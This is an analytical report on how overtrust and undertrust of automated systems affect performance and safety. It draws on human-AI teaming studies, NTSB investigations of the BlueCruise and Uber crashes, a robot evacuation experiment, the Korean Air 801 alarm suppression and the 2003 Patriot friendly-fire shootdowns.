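A rough calculation shows how average performance can improve even when misleading predictions cause large losses. It assumes that every prediction is either fully correct, which improves performance by 60 per cent, or fully misleading, which reduces it by 108 per cent. These figures are the midpoints of the two ranges. If 5 per cent of predictions are misleading, average performance still improves by about 52 per cent (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108). It falls below that of unaided people only if more than about 36 per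 cent of predictions are misleading. Using the ends of the ranges instead, predictions have to be right between 59 and 69 per cent of the time to break even, which is close to Wickens and Dixon's figure. The similarity may be a coincidence, since real predictions are often neither fully right nor fully wrong. Missing an emergency also matters more than raising needless concern, so patients could be worse off even if average performance on the ratings broke even.

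The testers deliberately included cases with bad predictions, so the study does not show how often nurses would meet them at work. The participants, about 97 per cent of them students, read old records with no patient present. A trial in real hospitals had a much more favourable result for a different early-warning tool, which analyses nurses' notes. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, the trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters in 74 clinical units, about half of them with the tool, and the tool reduced patients' risk of death by 35.6 per cent.

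The two results are compatible, because a tool can help patients overall and still mislead a nurse about some of them. A trial that counts total deaths would not identify those patients. In their journal paper *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods propose that evaluators of such a tool should at least test people and AI together, on cases where the AI performs strongly, moderately and poorly.

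### Too much trust and too little

An experiment can miss the performance lost to undertrust if it compares people who have a machine with people who don't. Someone who ignores a good machine performs about as well as she would without one, so the comparison shows no loss. Researchers can detect this loss only by comparing the team's performance with what the machine could have achieved.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared human-AI combinations with people alone and AI alone across 106 experiments. On average, the combinations performed better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better performer, the combinations tended to do worse when that was the AI and better when it was the people.

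In one of their examples, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. People working with the AI would have been right 4 percentage points more often if they had never overruled it. In another, classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Those participants must have been fairly good at recognising when to follow the AI and when to overrule it.

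Undertrust is a plausible explanation for the loss on hotel reviews, but Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison does not establish it. People whose trust matched the AI's average accuracy could still have overruled it on reviews it had judged correctly. Comparing the team with the better of the person or the AI alone is also a demanding standard, because the team often does not know beforehand which will do better.

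Apart from wasted time, a team that undertrusts a machine loses at most the benefit the machine would have brought. Overtrust can do more damage because it can leave the team worse off than if it had no machine. This happened to the nursing students if overtrust is why they followed misleading predictions. The players in the pothole game who kept using the drone during the storm may be another example, although they were also short of time.

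As machines improve, trusting them too little becomes more harmful to team performance than trusting them too much. People are less often misled by a machine that rarely fails, but they lose more each time they needlessly refuse to use it, as the inspector did when she kept doing work that her updated drone would have done better.

People may also fail to notice that a machine is making them perform worse. Morey and colleagues recount a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 per cent faster. Unlike most of these studies, METR's study recorded both a mistaken belief about the machine's value and a loss of performance. It does not show that the belief caused the loss, but developers who think a tool is saving them time have little reason to stop using it.

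### A simulation with high trust and poor results

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports what looks like a case of overtrust. In its simulations, the scenario with the least reliable robots had the highest trust, at 73.2 out of 100, and the lowest task success, at 33.4 per cent. Kalluri ran each scenario 50 times, simulating five people and five robots over about 33 hours of work.

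| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | 50.9% |
| "Optimal" | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | 57.0% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% |

The ranking of final trust depends heavily on the starting values. Kalluri set trust at 70 in the unreliable-robot scenario and at 20 in the trust-recovery scenario, where the robots were most reliable. Trust rose by only about 3 points with the unreliable robots, the smallest increase in the table, and by about 18 with the most reliable ones. The simulated people's trust did respond to the robots' performance, but not enough to make up for the difference in starting values.

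Oddly, trust rose even with robots that were only 40 per cent reliable. Each failure had 1.5 times the effect of a success, yet gains in trust exceeded losses in every scenario. Kalluri attributes this to mechanisms in the model that keep building and repairing trust, and suggests that real teams may behave similarly when such mechanisms are active. But trust fell in the drone-crew experiment, where real people dealt with repeated failures.

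Kalluri checked the model against correlations from the 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and others. The model matched the correlations for four of the eight factors, including robot reliability, but not for the robot's warmth, the person's expertise, the person's experience with robots, or how often the two collaborated. All eight factors are influences on trust, so even a perfect match would not show that the model correctly represents how trust affects performance, which is what matters for estimating how much performance teams lose.

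In the simulation, that relationship seems weak. When Kalluri varied one setting at a time, robot reliability accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in task success. How often the robots communicated accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in trust but only 1 per cent of the variation in success. The trust-recovery scenario had the largest gap between trust and reliability, about 52 points of undertrust, but it also had the best results because its robots were right more often. The unreliable robots would have produced poor results even if everyone had known exactly how unreliable they were.

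### What the experiments can say about trust

Only some of these studies measured trust, and those that found the clearest losses did not.

| Study | Measure of trust | What it compares performance with |
|---|---|---|
| Demir and colleagues; McNeese and colleagues | Questionnaire after each session | Other crews with the same kind of pilot |
| Hartzler and colleagues | Ratings during the mission | Missions with different advice or workload |
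| Wickens and Dixon | None | People without the aid |
| Onnasch and colleagues | None | People with less automation |
| Morey and colleagues | None reported | People without AI |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | None | The better of person and AI alone |
| Kalluri | Simulated value | Other simulated scenarios |

The comparisons with unaided people give the best estimates of how much a machine can harm performance. To attribute that harm to overtrust, researchers would also need to ask participants how often they expected the machine to be right on each kind of case, then check whether those who most overestimated it lost the most performance. The two experiments that asked about trust had no unaided group, so they can't be used to measure the harm.

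The machines in these experiments also differ from those teams use now. The hidden drone pilot had such a limited vocabulary that participants needed sheets of example messages to communicate with it. Current software understands ordinary language far better, which removes some of the misunderstandings that the experimenters staged. But a navigator may be less likely to notice an error in a fluent answer than in a clumsy one.

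Experimenters also make machines fail often to have enough failures to study. The drone crews faced an autonomy failure in every mission after the first, and each failure reminded them to watch the pilot. A team whose machine fails once a year gets no such reminders and little practice at recovering. That team may lose more performance in a single failure than the drone crews did, even if it loses less over the year.

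Results from older AI systems need similar caution. Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published up to mid-2023, and the developers in METR's study used tools from early 2025. If newer systems outperform people on more tasks, overruling the AI will reduce accuracy for more teams, as it did for the people judging hotel reviews.

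## How does miscalibrated trust injure people?

Experiments rarely put anyone in danger, so most of the evidence about injuries comes from accident investigations. Investigators work backwards from the injury to what people did and, if they can, what they believed. The evidence from two crashes in early 2024, which killed three people, is unusually detailed because the cars recorded where their drivers were looking.

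Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on mapped highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel. The driver must still watch the road and take over when the system misses something, which makes this a form of supervisory control. A camera on the steering column monitors the driver's gaze. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, published its final report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, in March 2026.

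### San Antonio, February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E out of San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, slightly above the limit. A Honda CR-V was stopped ahead in the centre lane. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving. The Honda's driver died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries.

The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and the Honda was in view for the last 400 metres, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. A driver further ahead had changed lanes in time to miss it. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. His car recorded this sequence:

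- 29 seconds before impact, an alert told him to look at the road, which meant that he had looked away for at least 5 seconds.
- 8 seconds before impact, with the Honda about 270 metres ahead, he received a second alert of the same kind.
- In the last 5 seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

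He watched the road for 1 of the last 5 seconds. (One passage in the report gives a total of 0.4 seconds, but the listed glances add up to 1.) During his longest look at the screen, the car travelled 53 metres.

People are especially likely to miss something unexpected in such short glances. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes, only 1 per cent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 per cent of trials. A driver on an empty highway at night has just as little reason to expect a stopped car.

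The car's automation did not help. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because road signs and bridges could otherwise trigger sudden braking. The owner's manual does not mention this. The separate emergency braking system can react to stationary vehicles, but Ford told investigators it would not expect the current generation to do so at highway speed in the dark. The car was therefore much less reliable with this hazard than in ordinary traffic. The driver had owned it since it was new and had driven it almost 12,000 miles, but that experience probably taught him little about how it handled stationary vehicles at night.

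According to the final report, a stretched filament in one of the Honda's bulbs indicates that a brake or parking light was on at the moment of impact, and police video shows the car's lights on and a hazard light flashing when officers arrived. Early accounts suggested that the Honda was unlit, and the driver who avoided it said that neither its tail lights nor its hazard lights were working, according to an Associated Press story carried by WTOP. The bulb is the stronger evidence because it dates from the collision. Investigators never learned why the Honda had stopped, but the reason may have been its driver's blood alcohol level, which was about four times the Texas standard for impairment.

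### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving another Mach-E at 72 mph through a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

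NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A second blood sample also contained cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date in March 2026, WTOP reported.

She received an alert for looking away 26 seconds before impact, but for the last 5 seconds the monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was watching the road. A single image from its camera, taken 2 seconds before the crash, shows her left hand at the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark object that resembles a phone. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position in a similar car and told him to look at a phone. The system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen,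 because its camera faced the driver and could not see an object between the wheel and the road. Phone use is likely but unproven, because her records show no call or text at the time of the crash and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

Her speed reduced the time she had to react. The bend in the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra from about 160 metres, which gave her 5 seconds at 71 mph but would have given her 8 seconds at 45 mph. She may have had less time, because another car just ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and could have hidden them. Her car's sensors identified a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking required 5. Ford offered a feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 mph above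 the limit.

The two drivers slipped past the monitoring in different ways. NTSB compares Ford's system with the requirements of Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates cars for safety and demands better monitoring for its top ratings:

| Driver's behaviour | Ford's system in these cars | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
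| Repeated short looks away | A glance of 0.2 seconds at the road resets the timer | Alert after 10 seconds in total within any 30; only a 2-second look at the road resets the count |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counts as watching the road | System must detect it |

Under Ford's rule, a driver who glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds just before each 5-second limit could look away about 96 per cent of the time without an alert. In San Antonio, the driver looked away for an estimated 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. He would have exceeded the European limit in that time unless he had looked back at the road for 2 seconds at some point.

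### Did the drivers overtrust BlueCruise?

For both crashes, the final report gives the "probable cause" as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction "stemming from overreliance" on BlueCruise, with impairment as a further cause in Philadelphia. It lists the shortcomings of Ford's technology separately, as contributing factors. News coverage described overreliance on automation as a contributing factor, which understates its role in the report's findings.

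The NTSB defines overreliance as using an automated system without monitoring it properly, or in situations that its designers did not intend. This definition describes behaviour, is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call misuse, and does not address what the drivers believed. Neither driver gave the NTSB an interview, but the San Antonio driver told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. Investigators inferred his overreliance from his glances, the earlier alerts and signs that he understood the system.

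The driver may have overtrusted the car, expecting it to brake for anything in its path. Or he may have known that it could miss a stopped vehicle but misjudged how long he could look at a map. Drivers of ordinary cars also crash while reading screens, so distraction alone does not show that he trusted the automation.

Evidence about other drivers makes overtrust more plausible. Several studies of real driving cited by the NTSB found that people do more unrelated tasks when using partial automation than when driving themselves. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, owners of three makes of car said such tasks were safer with the system on. The share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the make.

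Ford had also measured what drivers believed. In a 2019 test of the developing system, 60 per cent of drivers wrongly expected the car to steer itself back if it left its lane, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10 per cent did not respond to the first warnings. Ford says that it improved the displays and messages before launch, and that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. These tests are better evidence of overtrust than the crash records because they measured what drivers expected, but they concern lane-keeping rather than stopped vehicles.

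The evidence of overtrust is weaker in the Philadelphia crash. Alcohol, speed and a phone could have caused it in a car with no automation. After an earlier alert, the driver held the phone where the camera could not detect it. The NTSB argues that this points to overreliance, but it could not establish how well the driver knew the system.

### Recommendations and Ford's reply

NTSB issued six new recommendations:

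- **To Ford:** make the monitoring system detect repeated short glances away and tell a look at a phone from a look at the road, with alerts timed to keep eyes off the road as briefly as possible.
- **To Ford:** keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.
- **To the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety:** require monitoring of this standard in all new cars with partial automation.
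- **To NHTSA:** require those cars to record what the automation and its warnings were doing before a crash.
- **To NHTSA:** require them to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes automatically.
- **To the Department of Transportation:** publish guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can handle.

It also repeated an earlier call for technology in all new cars that detects alcohol impairment and limits or prevents driving.

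None of the six recommendations is to teach drivers more about the system. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the technology was not a factor in these crashes, and that warnings and instructions have limited effect. But drivers who are familiar with the controls may still not know where the system fails. They could have read the whole manual without learning that the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph.

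Skores reports in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would give the recommendations "serious consideration". The first statement is consistent with the findings, because the cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles. In a story carried by ArcaMax, a spokesperson also called alcohol impairment a key factor. That fits the Philadelphia crash better than the one in San Antonio, where the person who had been drinking was in the stopped Honda and police saw no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated.

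NHTSA upgraded its own investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). The regulator told The Wall Street Journal it had received more than 2,000 reports of problems with BlueCruise or Ford's related features. Ford said about three dozen of them involved crashes, nine with the hands-free system.

### A safety driver in Tempe

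On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test vehicles, a modified Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was at the wheel. Unlike the Ford drivers, who were customers, she was employed specifically to supervise the vehicle.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash describes failures of both the software and its supervisor. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency manoeuvres by one second in such cases, because the company worried about false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Vasquez had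 spent much of the trip looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and braked only after the car hit Herzberg.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's poor supervision of its safety drivers and its failure to guard against "automation complacency". Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

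As in San Antonio, her behaviour is clearer evidence that she relied on the software than that she believed it was safe. A safety driver may become bored after many uneventful laps of the same route without concluding that the software is safe. In flight-simulator experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored automation poorly when its reliability stayed constant, even if that reliability was low.

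Uber's expectations are easier to establish. It had suppressed automatic braking because it assumed the safety driver would step in, and some months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one. The company relied too much on the driver, an example of what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse by designers and managers.

### When the driver overrides the automation

A crash involving an automated car does not show that anyone overtrusted the car. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Tesla's Autopilot system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, so the driver was controlling the car's speed. Pressing the accelerator, whether by mistake or on purpose, is different from failing to monitor an automated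 system.

Accounts of a BlueCruise crash in Ohio conflict. A Ford engineer reported that her husband had tried to turn the system off before their pickup hit a guardrail and rolled over, but that it would not disengage. Her husband told a court that the cruise control had malfunctioned. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that neither BlueCruise nor cruise control had been active in the last 20 seconds, and it told NHTSA that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. Ford has an interest in the answer, which is a good reason to give independent investigators access to the data. If Ford is right, it would be wrong to classify the crash as overtrust based on the couple's first report.

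### Following a robot in an emergency

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested overtrust in a setting that looked dangerous. A robot first led each of 26 participants to a meeting room. It took an efficient route with half of them, but with the other half it wandered into the wrong room and circled there before continuing. While the participant was in the meeting room, the experimenters filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The participant came out to find the robot directing people towards an unfamiliar back exit, although they could also leave the way they had come in.

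All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it lose its way. This suggests that the great majority of people would do so in these conditions, though the sample is too small to show that everyone would. If only 79 per cent of people would follow a robot after seeing it fail, all the members of a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in twenty.

The experimenters then had the robot make a more obvious mistake with six more people, directing them towards a dark room with furniture blocking part of the doorway. Two people left the way they had entered. The other four could have died in a real fire, because two tried to go into the room and two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them.

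However, nobody was in danger, and the participants may have suspected this, since they had volunteered for an experiment in a university building and saw smoke but no flames. They could reasonably have assumed that whoever put an emergency robot there had given it a safe route. Following the robot in the main experiment was not clearly a mistake either, because a robot that takes a poor route to a meeting room may still lead people to an exit. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people were tested with it.

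The result also differed from the group's earlier computer simulations, in which people became less willing to follow a robot after it made a mistake. Stress may explain the difference, since someone in a smoky corridor has less time to consider how the robot has performed. The robot's physical presence, or a belief that the experimenters were in control, may also explain it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the apparent danger while keeping the robot the same, but ethics limits how convincing they can make the danger.

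### Deaths and injuries from robots at work

Most people injured by robots at work were not following a robot's advice. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in government records covering 26 years. About 34 involved stationary robots, such as factory arms. In about 32, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these deaths happened during maintenance.

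In a later study, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents, with 93 injuries, in the severe injury reports that employers filed with the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54 of the accidents and typically amputated fingers or fractured bones in the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly resulted in fractures to the legs and feet.

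Neither study measured what the workers expected of the robots, so neither can tie any of these cases to miscalibrated trust. Trust may still have played a part that the records don't show. Layne's summary links "many" of the striking deaths to maintenance without giving a number, and it gives no separate totals for missing guards or unexpected start-up. These categories would overlap, because a technician may enter a cell through a gap in the fence to repair a robot, which then starts unexpectedly.

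A death in 1984 shows why the records are hard to interpret. A 34-year-old die-casting operator entered the working area of a running robot, apparently to clear scrap metal, and the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health investigated and noted that he had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier and that the rules forbade entering the area.

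He may have wrongly expected that the robot would not swing that far, or he may have known the danger and taken a risk to finish the job. In other accidents, a colleague restarts the robot without knowing that anyone is inside, or the worker wrongly thinks the power is off, which is different from trusting the machine to work well. Safety rules for maintenance depend on cutting and locking off the power because this protects people in all of these situations, whatever they believe.

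### A warning system that officials had silenced

Undertrust can injure people by leading someone to switch off a machine that would have warned of danger. On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill as it approached Guam at night, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar equipment included a system that warns controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the system, had suppressed its warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar, including along the entire final approach, because it produced too many nuisance alarms.

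The NTSB's accident report calculated that if the FAA had not suppressed the warnings, the controller would have received one 64 seconds before impact, in time to alert the crew. The main cause was the captain's mishandling of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to challenge him effectively. The report named the FAA's decision as a contributing factor.

This was disuse by an organisation. The controller on duty had no alarm to dismiss. The FAA was right that the system gave false alarms, but wrong to respond by silencing warnings almost everywhere, including where a true one mattered most. In Lee and See's terms, the decision lacked specificity. The FAA could have looked for the places and flight paths that produced the false alarms and suppressed warnings only there.

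Silencing the warnings also removed evidence that might have changed the FAA's mind. Similarly, soldiers in Iraq learned nothing more about the armed robot they left unused. By contrast, people in the laboratory experiments on false alarms could make a new decision each time an alarm sounded.

### Why injury counts are not injury rates

These cases don't show how often miscalibrated trust injures people. The NTSB has found overreliance in every partial-automation crash it has investigated, but it tends to choose crashes that raise questions about the technology.

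Wider crash counts are also a poor guide to how dangerous each company's cars are, because they depend on how the company learns of crashes. US manufacturers must report serious crashes if partial automation was in use within the previous 30 seconds. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents from data that the cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB concludes that the database probably misses many crashes.

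Even a complete count would need a measure of exposure, such as the miles people drove with the system on. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that manufacturers report those miles. In 2026 it closed that recommendation as an "unacceptable action" by NHTSA and replaced it with the new one on recording crash data, which does not cover mileage.

Ford told The Wall Street Journal that its customers had travelled more than half a billion miles with BlueCruise. Three deaths in 500 million miles would be 0.6 per 100 million, about half the US average for all driving in 2023. That comparison favors BlueCruise because its hands-free mode works only on limited-access highways, which are safer than other roads, and because the cars are new. Two fatal crashes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. If such crashes happen at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth of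 the observed rate to more than three times as high.

A fairer comparison uses similar cars on similar roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW models with partial automation to rates for the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. Partial automation did not reduce crashes further. This result reflects the technology as people use it, including their overtrust, and does not isolate the effect of trust.

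To find the injury rate from overtrust itself, researchers would need to know how common overtrust is among people who arrive safely, as well as among those who crash. Suppose 30 out of 40 drivers who crash had overtrusted their cars. If overtrusting drivers account for 75 per cent of all miles driven with the system on, they crash no more often per mile than other drivers. If they account for 25 per cent, they crash nine times as often per mile, even though the 40 crash reports would look the same.

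Inattentive use of these systems seems to be common. In one study of everyday driving with a system that requires hands on the wheel, drivers received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Nearly all of those lapses must have ended harmlessly, so an investigator who finds the same behaviour before a fatal crash cannot assume it set that driver apart from others.

The robot figures have the same gap. Layne counted 41 deaths in 26 years, or between one and two a year, but not the hours people spent within reach of a robot. If those hours doubled while deaths stayed level, the risk per hour would have halved. A rate for maintenance work would need its own count of hours, because technicians spend far less time near robots than production workers but often work inside the guards.

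## How has miscalibrated trust contributed to mission failures?

The clearest mission failures linked to misplaced trust come from air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people aboard. These were critical task failures because the crews were there to protect coalition forces. Investigators also know roughly how many friendly aircraft flew safely in the same weeks, a measure of exposure that is missing for the car crashes.

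The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance over the 30 days of the campaign. The coalition deployed about 60 fire units to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success".

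In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing equipment around the people who use it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's research into the human side of the two shootdowns.

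### A Tornado classified as a missile

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them, so they fired in self-defence and killed the pilot and navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes, including that the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad. These criteria covered the many types in use around the world, not just the threat known to exist in Iraq, and a Tornado starting its descent met them.

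A reply from the Tornado's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system would have prevented the classification. IFF sends a coded radio signal to an aircraft, and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The Tornado's system had passed a check on the ground, but it probably lost power later without triggering a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery couldn't try a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used because it had not loaded the codes. A power failure might have prevented a reply to that code too.

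The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Accounts differ on how much time the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley gives less than 10 seconds. The crew could have called the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in 10 seconds they could do little except accept or reject the computer's label. The longer figure is probably better founded, because the British inquiry had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified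 the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew had little reason to wait, since the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. The crew relied on a wrong label partly because their orders allowed it and their training encouraged it. They may also have trusted the label completely, but someone with private doubts could have made the same decision.

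### A false missile and a real aircraft

After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires unless the crew stops it, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley (*Patriot Wars*, 2017) thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

On 2 April, this precaution contributed to the second shootdown. Navy pilot Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over Iraq. In his last e-mail home, he had named avoiding American Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported. Hawley describes what happened on the ground:

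1. Radar interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare for an engagement.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. As the Patriot missile neared the false target, its own seeker began searching. It found White's aircraft and destroyed it.

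The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He expected them to wait for another order, and they did not. Human factors researchers call this *mode confusion*, which means misunderstanding what a machine will do in its current setting. It differs from the overtrust suspected in the Tornado case, because his order does not show that he believed the missile was real. His commanders had already become less willing to let Patriot act alone.

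An Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. He says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports Central Command's finding that two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Soldiers can break a launch rule while acting on habits from training, and Central Command's public summary did not identify the procedures, so it is hard to tell how far the two accounts conflict.

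In a third friendly-fire incident, an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the pilot had received a warning that a radar was targeting him and assumed the radar was an enemy's. Nothing in the account ties the attack to his trust in Patriot.

### How the crews came to trust Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the Army briefly deployed in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A high risk of error was acceptable for Safeguard because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many more objects that are hard to tell apart. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

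Crews began using it in combat during the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to manage each step. There were anecdotal reports that Patriot had come close to engaging friendly aircraft, but it did not shoot any down. Hawley says the Army came home full of confidence in the system. He describes a culture that emphasised "trusting the system without question".

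The Army had evidence that this confidence was excessive. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify the objects it tracked, but developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and operator training, tactics and standing procedures did not cover it. Crews continued to believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. They had no realistic way to calibrate their trust, because the people who knew about the errors did not tell them and combat was too rare to reveal many.

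The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had trained mainly to recognise generic threats, with too little attention to false alarms and the particular threat from Iraq. The Army's own board criticised Patriot training for "rote drills". Such drills can make a crew fast and consistent without teaching it when the computer is likely to be wrong. Army staffing practices also tended to put inexperienced people in important positions.

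Hawley traces the shootdowns to "undisciplined automation", his term for what Parasuraman and Riley call the abuse of automation by designers. It left Patriot crews with a monitoring job that nobody had properly defined or tested. Hawley says this led to misuse and automation bias.

Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that a member of the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. But the Defense Science Board also found that the Army trained operators to trust the software, and the British inquiry listed training and firing doctrine among the causes of the Tornado's loss.

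These findings describe what the Army taught but don't measure what the crews believed. The job's conditions could also explain some failures of attention. Michael Vane, the general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People doing such work may monitor a machine badly even if they have doubts about it.

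### One error in 20,500 flights

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights by one aircraft, during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board reviewed. Patriot crews wrongly engaged friendly aircraft on two of those flights, or about one in 20,500, but those two errors made up 18 per cent of the 11 US engagements.

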